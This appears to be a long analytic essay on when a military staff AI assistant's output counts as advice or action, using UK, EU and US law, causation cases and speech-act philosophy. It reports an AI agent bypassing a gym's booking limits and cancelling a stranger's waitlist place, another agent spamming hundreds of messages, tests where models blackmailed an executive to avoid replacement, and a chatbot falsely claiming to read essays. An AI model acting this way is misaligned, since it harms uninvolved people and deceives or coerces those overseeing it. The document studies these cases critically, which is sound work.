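Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced its Article 22 with new articles that took full effect on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

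The Act makes such decisions easier to take. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from banning them with exceptions to allowing them with safeguards. An organisation must tell people about a significant automated decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

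The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations on what counts. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, advises that human review be timely, meaningful and competent, and more than a token gesture. Timeliness and competence are also two of the conditions for an independent check.

Britain's intelligence services are subject to a much weaker test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer with an approval button has that opportunity even if the officer never reads anything. The Act also lets police forces omit the usual safeguards for reasons such as national security, if they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable with meaningful human involvement. Reconsideration might help someone whom the police have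 wrongly put on a watch list, but it cannot undo the harm from a missile strike.

One statute therefore contains three versions of human review: a real part in the decision, a chance to take part, and a review afterwards. The weaker versions apply to the organisations whose work most resembles that of a headquarters.

### Reasons a doctor can check

US medical law approaches the problem through the design of the software. Software for diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. A 2016 statute exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. To escape regulation, software must meet four criteria:

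- It does not process medical images or signals, such as scans or heart traces.
- It works from medical information, such as test results, patient records or published studies.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not primarily rely on the software.

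Two of the FDA's examples show how the last criterion works. In one, software ranks cancer drugs for a patient by searching a database of clinical studies. It gives the doctor the full reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. In the other, software ranks treatments for depression by a similar method but provides neither the full reports nor the matching studies. Both doctors may ignore the ranking, but the cancer software is exempt and the depression software is a device because only the cancer doctor can check the reasons for the ranking.

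Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the last criterion however clear its explanation, because the professional probably won't have time to examine the reasons. The FDA also says that urgency makes automation bias worse. The agency does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from ordinary records, but it does intend to regulate the same software if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. Earlier guidance treated urgency mainly as a sign that software was directing the doctor. The 2026 text connects urgency mostly with the doctor's ability to review the reasons, according to the National Law Review.

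The exemption depends on what the software's maker intends and provides, so the cancer software is still exempt if a doctor never opens the studies. This avoids a problem with the independent-check criterion, under which an output's class can change when a new officer comes on shift. However, the FDA's rule doesn't account for careless readers, and the SCHUFA approach would. The agency does note that developers may need to test whether users can review the reasons in practice.

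The recipient's competence also matters. Software that gives similar recommendations to patients or their carers does not qualify for the exemption, even if it shows all its sources.

### Preparatory tasks in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many that help choose job applicants or assess people for credit. Article 6(3) exempts some of these systems if they do not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists the four ways to qualify: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already completed, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment.

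The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, interpret "preparatory" more strictly than just meaning that someone else decides later. That looser meaning would cover nearly everything a military staff does. Enzai, an AI governance company, quotes the draft as saying that "the conditions must be interpreted narrowly". According to BRCC's *When does AI become “high-risk”?*, formatting text, organising information and finding duplicates can qualify, but a company can't rely on the exemption merely because a person formally remains in the process. The exemption depends on whether the people who decide systematically rely on the output.

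The draft also denies the exemption to any component of a larger system whose joint outputs materially influence a decision about someone, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains. So a developer could not split a recruitment tool into five agents and exempt them all by calling each one's work preparatory. The same reasoning would apply to the agents that built the briefing at the Command and General Staff College.

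A system on the high-risk list always stays there if it profiles people, a lawyer told ITPro. The details could still change, because the Commission has promised final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Act does not cover a staff assistant built only for a military headquarters. The US rules on final agency action have a narrower exclusion, for military authority exercised in the field in time of war or in occupied territory.

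### Two test outputs under borrowed rules

The author's label isn't enough in any of these systems. The Fish and Wildlife Service and SCHUFA both lost, even though the Service's opinion was officially advisory and SCHUFA insisted that it only supplied information. Instead, American judges look for legal consequences, the European court looked at actual reliance, and the FDA looks at whether a reader could check the reasons.

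The table applies each rule to the comparison and the approved list, assuming that a headquarters has adopted the rule and that the rule covers the subject matter. "Regulated" means the software would lose its exemption, whether or not anyone called its output a decision.

| Borrowed rule | Comparison | Approved list |
|---|---|---|
| US final agency action | Advice | Advice, if the officer is free to refuse |
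| GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA | Advice | Decision |
| UK rule for most organisations | Advice | Probably a decision |
| UK rule for intelligence services | Advice | Advice |
| FDA decision-support rule | Exempt, if it shows its basis and the planner has time | Regulated, if the work is urgent or the basis is hidden |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | Probably regulated | Regulated |

The comparison is mostly easy to classify because it sets out three courses of action without recommending one, so the planner has no answer to adopt automatically. But under the FDA's rule, the exemption would depend on details that don't matter under the other rules. If the assistant lists "weak bridge" as a risk of the northern route, the planner needs to know whether that came from last week's engineer report or a ten-year-old map.

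Article 6(3) gives the oddest result. A comparison of strengths and risks is meant to influence the choice between routes, so it probably wouldn't count as "preparatory" if that word is read narrowly. That may be sensible for recruitment software, where the result is that the supplier takes on a set of duties. But the test would be useless for separating advice from action, because it would class the clearest advice among the eight outputs as action.

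The rules disagree more about the approved list. Under *Franklin* and *Dalton* it is a recommendation, because no strike follows until the officer approves a target. Under SCHUFA it is a decision if the officer relies on the ranking and approves almost every target listed. It is probably also a decision under the British rule for most organisations, since a few seconds per target leaves little room for meaningful involvement. Under the rule for the intelligence services it is not a decision, because the officer could have pressed "reject".

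SCHUFA provides the best test for a list that officers already use, but it can't classify a new list that nobody has relied on yet. For that, a headquarters could adapt the FDA's rule and treat a target list as advice only if it showed the evidence for each entry and officers had time to read it. The headquarters could then measure how officers actually behaved. The FDA's rule would probably not exempt a list that software had built by analysing images, since its exemption excludes medical images even when a doctor can review every step.

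### Short time and the duty to obey

Some of this reasoning fails in a headquarters because judges can take years to classify an output. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. A brigade needs a classification before the first use, so the assistant's runtime has to classify the output before the message goes out.

The FDA's exemption does not cover urgent work, so it would also exclude much of what a brigade does in combat. Hospitals can reserve it for unhurried work, such as planning treatment for a chronic disease. Copying the rule would not ban assistants from urgent work, however. The FDA regulates urgent medical software as a device, which can mean a review before the software goes on sale. The military equivalent would be to test an assistant thoroughly before officers depend on it, as with collision avoidance equipment.

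The legal remedies also fit military targeting poorly. British law lets a person comment on an automated decision and contest it, and OQ could demand an explanation of her score. A brigade can't offer these remedies to the people on its target list, so someone inside the headquarters would have to challenge the list for them.

In SCHUFA, banks were free to lend to people with low scores but almost never did, so the German court could infer that the score determined the decision. The same inference does not hold when a battalion follows almost every order from its brigade, because soldiers have a legal duty to obey lawful orders, whether an officer or an assistant drafted them. Measures of reliance therefore have to focus on the officer who decides whether to issue the order.

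That officer is also under orders. Suppose the brigade commander, worried about delays, directs the staff to approve every target on the assistant's list unless they can document an error. The officer can still press "reject", but rejecting a target on a hunch would now disobey the commander. The officer would be in a similar position to the Bureau's staff, who could ignore the biological opinion only at the risk of a penalty. Even under the American test, there would be a good case for treating the list as a decision, although the software had not changed.

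## Whether it affects people who did not ask for it

Under the third-party criterion, an output is an action if it changes the situation of someone other than the requester without any further choice by that person or the requester. The criterion concerns people like those who live beside the targets. Unlike the officer, they can't argue about the commander's instruction, because they don't know that the list exists.

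A person's position here includes their duties, possessions, safety and what others know about them. Any change outside the assistant's workspace meets the boundary criterion, but this criterion also requires that somebody's position change. For example, a log entry outside the workspace that no person will ever read meets the boundary criterion but affects nobody.

Much of the criterion's appeal comes from the ordinary moral view that people have more freedom to take risks themselves than to impose them on others. When a planner asks for a summary and gets a poor one, the main loss is the planner's own morning, but if the assistant reserves a bridge for the wrong hour, another unit may have to wait in the open.

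### The third parties of a headquarters

A brigade exists to change other people's positions, so almost anything it produces could eventually affect somebody. Five groups matter most:

- Subordinate units have to carry out what the headquarters issues. Their soldiers have accepted the commander's authority, which is different from accepting text that no officer has read.
- Neighbouring units share roads, radio frequencies and drones with the brigade, which does not command them.
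- Allies share data under agreements and can learn about the brigade's plans from its questions.
- Civilians have no part in the planning and may suffer the worst effects.
- Adversaries are the people the brigade intends to affect, and their reactions may harm the other four groups.

People can also agree to an effect beforehand. If four battalion commanders have allowed the assistant to make routine updates to the fuel timetable in their shared folder, they are not third parties to those updates. They are still third parties to an operations order that the assistant puts in the same folder. A headquarters can't get this kind of agreement from the civilians near a target.

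### A stranger on a waiting list

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported on a man it called Andrew, who used an AI agent to book his gym classes. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that connects a model to websites, calendars and messaging services. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent got round the gym's booking limits and reserved classes months in advance. Andrew, who was fourth on a waiting list, then asked whether it could also move him up. The agent removed the person in first place and told Andrew he was now third. When he asked it to undo the change, it replied that it could not add the person back.

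Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) explains that the booking system had no safeguard to stop one customer from cancelling another's reservation. Axios reports that Andrew asked the agent to move him up, while Information Age reports that he asked whether it could, and that the agent said it had "tested" the removal. If the Information Age version is right, the agent treated a question as an instruction and tested the answer on a real person. In the same way, a staff assistant might send a drone when a planner asks, "could we get a drone over the bridge at dawn?"

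The removal was an action under either version. Andrew had chosen a goal, but he made no further choice before the agent cancelled the stranger's place, and the stranger made no choice.

The classes booked months ahead are harder to judge, because every booking in a popular class takes a place that somebody else might have wanted. The criterion works better if it counts people as affected only when they lose something they already hold, such as a place in a queue, or a fair chance under rules that everyone else follows. Otherwise, buying the last loaf in a shop would be an action against the next customer. An ordinary booking causes neither loss, but Andrew's early bookings denied a fair chance to other customers, who had to wait for the gym to open those classes for booking.

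The story depends heavily on Andrew's account. He told ABC News that he works for a company selling AI products to other businesses, and Information Age reports considerable public scepticism. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* names the model as Claude Opus 4.6, but OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the exact model was unspecified and that the latest models from leading laboratories usually reject such behaviour.

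The day after ABC's report, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which advises the public on cyber security, published a notice about the case (ASD, 2026). ASD recommends that a person review, approve and monitor an agent's actions, "particularly where interactions with third-party services or other users may occur". The notice relies on ABC's report, so it does not independently confirm the story, but ASD treats review as most important where an agent's actions may affect other people. Andrew typed both requests and read the results, but to protect the stranger he would have had to see the proposed cancellation before the agent carried it out.

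The stranger would also have needed a way to complain. Shi and DiFranzo argue that an affected outsider may need to know only what happened, who claimed the authority for it, which organisation is responsible and how to get it corrected. Of the 63 papers and documents they examined, only one clearly described a way to challenge an agent's action. Andrew later had his agent email the software's provider about the flaw. This might protect future customers, but it would not restore the stranger's place.

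### When another person's choice intervenes

The clause about further choice reflects an old idea about responsibility. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré examined how courts and ordinary speakers decide who caused a result. They found that when another person steps in with a free, informed and deliberate act, the first person is usually not responsible for what follows. In one of their examples, someone throws a lighted cigarette into bracken and starts a small fire. If a breeze fans the flames and the forest burns down, that person caused the forest fire. But if the flames are dying and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it.

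The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reached a similar result in *R v Kennedy* (2007). Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to a man who injected himself and died. The judges quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because the man was an informed adult who had freely chosen to inject the drug, though supplying the heroin was still a crime.

On this view, a comparison of routes is advice because a competent planner decides what to do with it. If the assistant sends the convoy itself, its output is an action because only software, which makes no choices, comes between that output and the convoy's departure. The assistant can't be guilty of a crime, so the principle is useful mainly for working out the responsibility of the people who built, connected and used it.

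Someone else's later choice does not always excuse the person whose earlier act made the harm possible. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), an English court held a decorator liable after he left a client's house unlocked and a thief walked in. The thief chose to steal, but the decorator was supposed to lock the door precisely to keep thieves out. Similarly, if a headquarters relies on its assistant to flag hospitals near targets, whoever supplied a version that misses them can't simply blame the officer who approved the strike.

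Adversaries raise the same problem. Suppose a drone over a bridge alerts an enemy battery, which shells the village beside it. The enemy chose to fire, so on Hart and Honoré's principle the enemy caused the deaths. But the brigade may have been able to foresee the shelling. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions addresses this kind of risk. It requires parties to avoid, as far as feasible, placing military objectives near densely populated areas, even though the enemy decides whether to attack them.

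Scale also weakens the principle for AI systems. A human adviser often can't tell whether one commander will take one piece of advice. The developer of an assistant that serves forty brigades might know that officers accept 70 per cent of its suggestions, and could predict the total effect of a bias. Each officer is still free to refuse a suggestion and stop a particular mistake, so the distinction between advising and acting still holds for a single output, but it is a much weaker excuse for the developer.

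### Deception, pressure and duty

Hart and Honoré's principle applies only to free and informed choices, so it excludes three kinds of decision that are common in a headquarters.

A person who is deceived, even by accident, has not made an informed choice. An officer who approves a strike from a list that omits a school next to the target has not chosen to endanger the school, whether the omission was the work of a hostile programmer or an ordinary error.

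Threats make a choice less free, and so can milder pressure. If a screen automatically approves a target after ten seconds, hesitating has the same effect as consenting, even though the screen doesn't threaten the officer.

A duty to obey matters most for subordinate units. After the assistant publishes an order, hundreds of soldiers may decide to get into their vehicles, but they do so because they believe they must. That belief is part of what makes the text an order rather than a suggestion, so their decisions don't turn it into advice.

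### Developers' rules on harm to others

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models, says they should be helpful to society as well as to the people they work with. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others.

In the constitution, Anthropic also holds unrequested behaviour to a higher standard than requested behaviour, and generally considers direct harm worse than facilitated harm, which occurs through another person's free actions. The table combines these two distinctions.

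| | Direct harm | Facilitated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody requested it | An agent cancels a stranger's place after its user asks what is possible | The assistant adds an unrequested target to a list, and an officer checks and approves it |
| Somebody requested it | A planner has the assistant file a request that takes another unit's drone | An officer asks for a list of targets, then checks and approves one |

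The entries are ranked by responsibility, not by the size of the harm. In the top left entry, where Anthropic's standard is strictest, somebody lost a place on a gym waiting list, while both entries on the right could lead to deaths.

If the AI Incident Database identified the model correctly, the agent that removed the stranger ran on an Anthropic model. A developer's written rules are therefore a poor substitute for a booking system that prevents one customer from cancelling another's place.

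OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) included a goal of preventing serious harm "to users or others". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists harm minimization among five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value includes taking account of the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. That is broader than a rule against direct harm, because a strike can be a foreseeable consequence of a target list even when an officer freely decides to carry it out.

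According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the revision also moved the instruction to control and communicate side effects from the root level, which users cannot override, to the user level, which they can. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he cites an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. The difficulty for third parties is that someone else can waive their protection. Andrew could have told his agent to ignore side effects, and the stranger would have borne them. OpenAI's firm limits on harm still apply whatever the user wants.

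Under another root-level rule, a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. This would be useful in a brigade, which rehearses constantly, because an assistant that mistook a live radio network for part of an exercise could send a practice message to a real neighbouring unit. OpenAI also doesn't want its models to get round a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step, so an assistant that isn't allowed to cancel another unit's drone shouldn't ask a scheduling agent to do it.

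### Deleted notes and recommended targets

Suppose the planner asks the assistant to tidy a private folder, and it deletes the only copy of three days' notes. Nobody else needed the notes, but most people would still call the deletion an action, so an output can be an action without affecting a third party. The boundary criterion doesn't classify the deletion as an action either, because the folder is inside the planner's workspace. The reversibility criterion does if there is no backup.

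A defender of the criterion could extend it to protect requesters from changes they did not approve. This would cover the notes if the planner had wanted to remove only duplicates. It would not cover a planner who asked to remove exactly those files, but that planner needs little protection.

An effect on third parties is not sufficient to make an output an action either. A recommendation to strike a depot may lead to the deaths of people who never asked for it, but it is still advice if an officer studies the imagery, considers the nearby houses and then decides. The criterion gives the right result here only because of its clause about further choice, which serves much the same purpose as the independent check, so a critic could reasonably ask what the reference to third parties adds.

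When an output could harm people who never agreed to the risk, a headquarters has a further reason to tolerate fewer errors and demand a better check. Suppose an officer spends ten careful minutes on a ranked list of coffee suppliers and ten on a ranked list of targets. Both lists are advice. If the coffee is bad, the people who drink it can complain, and the officer can change supplier next month. The people near a target have not consented to the risk, the officer's approval can't supply their consent, and no later correction will help those who die.

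### Whose agreement is missing

To apply the criterion before a call goes through, someone has to identify the people the call could affect. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) adapts a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum into five questions about an agent's action: who made the request, who receives the result, whose data or interests are involved, what the request involves, and under what authority the agent acts. The second and third questions are worth keeping separate because an output can put people at risk even if they never receive it.

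The sent message goes to a neighbouring unit whose commander has no duty to obey the brigade. If that commander knows that software wrote the message and that no officer has read it, and has time to consider it, then holding the road is a free choice. The message would then be closer to advice, although the boundary criterion classes it as an action. Without a label, however, the commander would probably assume that an officer had decided the road was important. That mistake makes the choice uninformed and the message an action. The assistant could avoid this by marking the message as unreviewed, though the neighbouring unit might then wait for an officer to confirm it.

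Messages can also burden people who don't respond to them. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that the software engineer Chris Boyd gave an OpenClaw agent access to his messaging app. The agent sent more than 500 messages to Boyd and his wife and also spammed random contacts. A radio operator who received that many requests would lose time that other units needed, even if each request was honest and easy to refuse.

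The ally agreed to questions like the partner query when it opened its database. The brigade's own battalions did not agree to the query, and it affects them because the ally's log now hints at where they will cross the river. This could lead to an attack only if another person chose to pass on the information or steal it, but the battalions' safety already depends on the discretion of more people than before. That is enough to make the query an action, though a less obvious one than the sent message.

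The class of the sensor request depends on whether the drone is already booked. If another unit had it at dawn and the brigade's request has higher priority, the software takes that coverage away without anyone deciding it should. Like the stranger at the gym, the other unit is affected by something it did not ask for. If the slot was free, no unit loses coverage, but people on the ground come under observation and an enemy may hear the drone.

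The runtime could check the queue before it files the request. If the slot is free and the brigade already has permission to fly in the area, the runtime could file it automatically. If another unit has the slot, the runtime could wait for agreement from that unit or from an officer with authority over both units. The planner's approval wouldn't be enough, because the planner gains the drone.

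## Orders and advice as speech acts

In philosophy, a "speech act" is something a person does in saying something, such as ordering, advising, warning or promising. An officer who commands two units can settle a quarrel between them over a drone by telling one to give it up, but a planner can't settle it with the same words, because a planner can only ask or advise. Under the speech-act criterion, an output is an action if it places people under a duty, as an order does, and advice if it gives them reasons and leaves them to decide.

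Soldiers already act on the distinction between orders and advice, so the criterion is easy to teach. It is harder to apply when software wrote the words and no officer takes responsibility for them.

### Command and counsel

"Do this" can be a command or a piece of advice. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), blamed this shared wording for much confusion. On his account, someone who commands expects obedience for no reason except their own will, while someone who advises gives reasons based on the good of the person being advised. A person can therefore have a duty to obey a command but never a duty to follow advice.

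Hobbes also thought that people who ask for advice cannot fairly punish the adviser for it, because whoever asks for counsel is its "author". By that reasoning, a headquarters planner who asks an AI assistant for a comparison is responsible if the comparison is bad. This seems fair when the planner could have seen the mistake, but much less fair when the mistake came from a software defect that only the developer could have found.

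Grammar is a poor guide to whether a speaker has given an order or advice. Hobbes observed that an army leader's encouragement is really command, phrased to make hard work easier to bear. A colonel who remarks that somebody ought to look at that bridge has probably given an order. Hobbes also says that counsel takes on the nature of a command if people promise in advance to follow it. Airline pilots are in roughly this position when their collision avoidance system issues an "advisory", as are officers whose commander has told them to approve every target on a list unless they can document an error.

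His test of who benefits is less convincing. A staff officer advises the commander for the brigade's sake, and a commander who orders a retreat may be saving the soldiers who receive the order. But his distinction between kinds of reasons still looks right, and H. L. A. Hart built on it in a 1982 essay on commands. For Hart, a command gives the hearer a reason to act that does not depend on the merits of the act. If the colonel had said "south" instead of "north", the hearer would have had the same reason to go south. The speaker also intends the command to cut short the hearer's own weighing of the pros and cons.

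Joseph Raz, Hart's former student, called a reason of this second sort "exclusionary", because it is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he imagined a soldier whose officer orders him to take a tradesman's van. A friend gives the soldier good arguments against obeying. The soldier admits that the friend may be right but thinks this doesn't matter, because orders bind even when they are mistaken.

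Suppose a battalion commander is choosing between a short northern route with a doubtful bridge and a long southern one across open ground. If the brigade engineer advises that the bridge will hold, the commander weighs this along with other considerations, and it may change the decision. If the brigade orders the battalion north, the commander may still believe that the southern route is better, but that belief no longer justifies taking it.

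An order does not exclude every other reason for acting. Soldiers must refuse a plainly criminal order, and US Army doctrine expects subordinates to use their initiative when circumstances have made an order out of date, such as when a battalion ordered to cross a bridge finds that it has collapsed. Advice can also replace the hearer's judgement, as when a patient does whatever the doctor recommends. But the patient chose to defer and can stop at any time without breaking a duty.

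Raz later argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying it than by deciding for themselves. Collision avoidance equipment might pass that test, and an assistant that picks routes might one day pass it too. But in armies, law and appointment determine who commands. A sergeant with excellent judgement still has no power to give orders to another brigade. If the assistant were accurate enough, a commander could be justified in ordering the staff to follow its routes, but that order would come from the commander.

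### What people do with words

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin introduced the vocabulary for speech acts in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). He distinguished three parts of speaking: saying words with a certain meaning (the locutionary act), what the speaker does in saying them (the illocutionary act), and what the speaker brings about by saying them (the perlocutionary act). *The Polite Liar* (2025) applies the distinction to a language model that states, without access to a calendar, that a meeting is at three. The model produces a sentence, the sentence works as a claim to know the time, and the user relies on it.

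The illocutionary act is what a sender does in saying something. Saying "hold the road until noon" might be an order, a request or a suggestion, depending on who sends it to whom. The perlocutionary act is the effect on the receiver, which might be that the unit holds the road or that it argues. A sender can give an order even if everyone ignores it, but has persuaded the unit only if the unit is convinced.

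An officer who shouts "fire" acts by producing words, so the common defence that AI assistants only produce words fails. Limiting "act" to orders does not rescue the defence, because advising is also something people do by speaking. Anyone who wants to separate the comparison from the issued order has to show that they are different kinds of speech act.

Austin's classes of speech acts don't help much in distinguishing orders from advice. He put ordering and advising together among the "exercitives", which exercise powers, rights or influence, along with appointing, dismissing and warning. The American philosopher John Searle distinguished the two in 1969, writing that advising resembles telling people what is best for them more than trying to get them to do it. But in his later, better-known scheme, he put both among the "directives", which aim to get the hearer to act. The other four classes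 cover stating facts, committing oneself, expressing feelings, and changing an institutional state by declaring it changed.

A sentence can also have the form of one class of speech act and serve as another. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025) gives the example of "the ice is thin", which states a fact and also warns the hearer not to step on the ice. Similarly, if the assistant's comparison lists "weak bridge" under the northern route, it describes the bridge and also warns the reader about that route.

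Orders and advice are both directives, so the useful distinction is between kinds of directive. Kim (2025), in *How to Guide with Words*, a doctoral thesis on moral advice, distinguishes "speaker-first" directives, such as commands, from "hearer-first" ones, such as advice. This returns to Hobbes's question of who benefits, but applies it to the aim of the act. Advice invites the hearer to think about the reasons and does not demand compliance. For Kim, the speaker's intentions determine which act it is, and the speaker's standing helps determine whether the act succeeds.

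Kim builds on the philosopher Marina Sbisà, who distinguishes among the rules that make an utterance count as advice, the maxims for advising well, and the standards for judging the advice afterwards. A planner could use these distinctions to sort complaints about an assistant. If nobody had the standing to advise the brigade on artillery, the assistant's output on it doesn't count as advice. If the assistant pushes one route without giving reasons, it breaks a maxim. If a bridge on that route then collapses under a truck, the advice was bad, however properly the assistant presented it.

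Kim also argues that the hearer can give the adviser standing. A friend who asks what to do makes it appropriate for the other to answer. Similarly, a planner who asks software for a comparison invites its advice, even though the software has no rank, and the planner can ignore that advice. Military authority comes from superiors, so battalions could not give the assistant the right to command them by agreeing that its orders are excellent.

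### What a military order needs

Austin called the conditions that a speech act has to meet its felicity conditions. If the procedure does not exist, the wrong person carries it out, or someone leaves out an essential step, the act "misfires" and is void. If the speaker is merely insincere, the act still counts but is an abuse. A promise made in bad faith is therefore still a promise. Applied to a military order, his conditions come to roughly four:

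- Authority. The person who gives the order must have the power to give it to these people on this subject. Austin imagined two people on a desert island, one of whom tells the other to gather wood. The other can fairly reply "I don't take orders from you", but could not say that to the captain of their ship.
- Accepted procedure. The order must go out in a way that the force recognises as giving an order. Thinking aloud at a map does not qualify.
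- Intention. The person must mean the words as an order. A commander who reads a draft aloud to check its wording has not ordered anything.
- Uptake. The recipient must recognise that it is an order. A battalion that never receives the message, or takes it for part of an exercise, has not disobeyed.

Most of these are visible in the Army's standard format for an operations order. The commander or an authorised representative signs the original, and a representative adds "For the Commander". Staff officers have no command authority, so those words show whose authority they are using. The Army also asks, in effect, for proof of uptake, since the format has a line asking recipients to acknowledge the order, which means to confirm that they have received and understood it.

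The 2019 edition of the US Manual for Courts-Martial explains what prosecutors must prove when a soldier disobeys a superior officer. As long as the soldier can understand the order, its form and how it reached the soldier do not matter. The order must direct that soldier to do or not do something specific, so a general appeal to obey the law is not enough, much as Hobbes distinguished urging from commanding. The officer must have authority to give the order, and the soldier must know that it came from a superior officer. The Joint Service Committee on Military Justice's *Current Publications* page lists the 2024 edition as current, and the White House's *Executive Order 14130* (2024) amended the part that covers disobedience, so a headquarters should write its procedures from the newer text.

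Form counts for so little in an order that even a tweet can be one. Task & Purpose, in an article on whether President Trump's tweets could be military orders, argued that a commander in chief's order need meet only four criteria from the Manual. Other officials usually review and negotiate presidential orders first, but nothing requires them to, so a hasty tweet from someone with authority can bind an entire navy. Language models are very good at the form of an order, but even a flawless five-paragraph order with every annex in place binds nobody unless someone with authority gives it.

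### One text in three places

Searle wrote the structure of a speech act as

F(p)

where p is the content and F is the force, meaning what the speaker does with that content. Let p be "2nd Battalion moves to the river at 0600". An officer can order p, advise it, ask whether it is wise or predict that it will happen, and the content stays the same throughout.

In the private draft, the assistant has supplied the propositional content, p, but nobody has yet given it any force towards the battalion. The planner might delete the draft or use it to show a new lieutenant what orders look like. The same content gains the force of an order when the commander signs the text and the headquarters sends it over the command network, though neither step adds anything to the plan.

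Four battalions can read the shared draft but can't tell whether it is an order. Nobody has told them to act on it, so by the strict conditions it is not one. But if the text is complete, it already includes the commander's typed name and the acknowledgement line, and a conscientious battalion officer may acknowledge it. The word "draft" at the top would help prevent this confusion, if the assistant included it.

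The assistant should therefore be unable to write whatever marks a text as an order. An officer's digital signature would work, if the battalions know to treat unsigned text as information only. Designers of software agents had a similar idea decades ago. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that two older languages for messages between programs, KQML and FIPA-ACL, define a fixed set of speech acts such as "inform", "request", "agree" and "propose". A headquarters could make its runtime attach such a label to every outgoing message and refuse to send anything labelled "order" without a signature.

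Labels alone would be easy to circumvent, even by accident. Most battalions would treat a message that reads "2nd Battalion is to move at 0600" as an order, even if it were labelled "inform". The runtime can only check the label, so readers have to know and apply the rule about signatures.

### Whether software can order or advise anyone

If speech acts require a speaker with intentions, an assistant may never perform one. Philosophers have debated this intensively since chatbots became common, focusing mostly on assertion, the act of stating something as true. Broadly, some argue that software cannot perform speech acts, some that it can, and others that it does so only on behalf of someone else.

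Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that words can have their ordinary meaning even if nothing with a mind produced them. Their main example is a writer who sent ChatGPT links to her essays and asked whether it was really reading them. It replied, "I am actually reading them—every word", though it had retrieved none of the texts. That reply could be false only if it meant something. An order written by software likewise means what it would mean from a colonel, which is why soldiers can carry it out, but whether anyone has given the order is a separate question.

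Justin Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues for the first camp in four steps.

1. Language models learn which words go with which, and nobody can learn causes from correlations alone. Church records from Murcia in Spain link prayers for rain to a 71 per cent higher chance of rain on a given day in the following month. The reason seems to be that droughts both prompt prayers and tend to end in rain, but the correlation by itself cannot settle that.
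2. Beliefs and intentions are things that cause behaviour, so a system with no grasp of causes has no concept of them.
3. A speaker who gives an order intends the hearer to act because the hearer recognises that very intention.
4. A language model cannot form an intention about what someone else will recognise, so it cannot order, request or advise.

The first step is the weakest for a staff assistant. It may hold for a model that has only read text, but developers now also train models on the results of the models' own tool use. A model that deletes a file and then finds it missing has intervened, which is what the theory behind Tiehen's argument requires for learning causes. Tiehen also writes that it would count against the view if language models regularly lied or made threats to get what they wanted. In 2025 Anthropic reported tests in which models from several companies, placed in an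 invented firm, blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. This is the right kind of evidence, but the researchers had built the scenario to leave few other ways out, so it does not show that models regularly behave this way.

Another argument for the first camp concerns accountability. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* quotes at length Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, who hold that asserting belongs to a practice in which people who say false things lose credibility and suffer for it. A chatbot may lose credibility, but that isn't bad for the chatbot. The argument extends easily to command. The army can relieve or court-martial an officer for a reckless order, but it could do nothing comparable to software.

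*Assertion and Belief* (2026) tested 12 models on sentences like "it is raining, but I don't believe it", which could be true but which nobody can sensibly assert. The models mostly recognised that something was wrong, but their written reasoning suggested that they were recalling a rule about such sentences rather than considering what the speaker must believe. Larger commercial models may do better. If the finding extends to orders, an assistant could spot a badly formed order without working out whether the sender had any right to give it.

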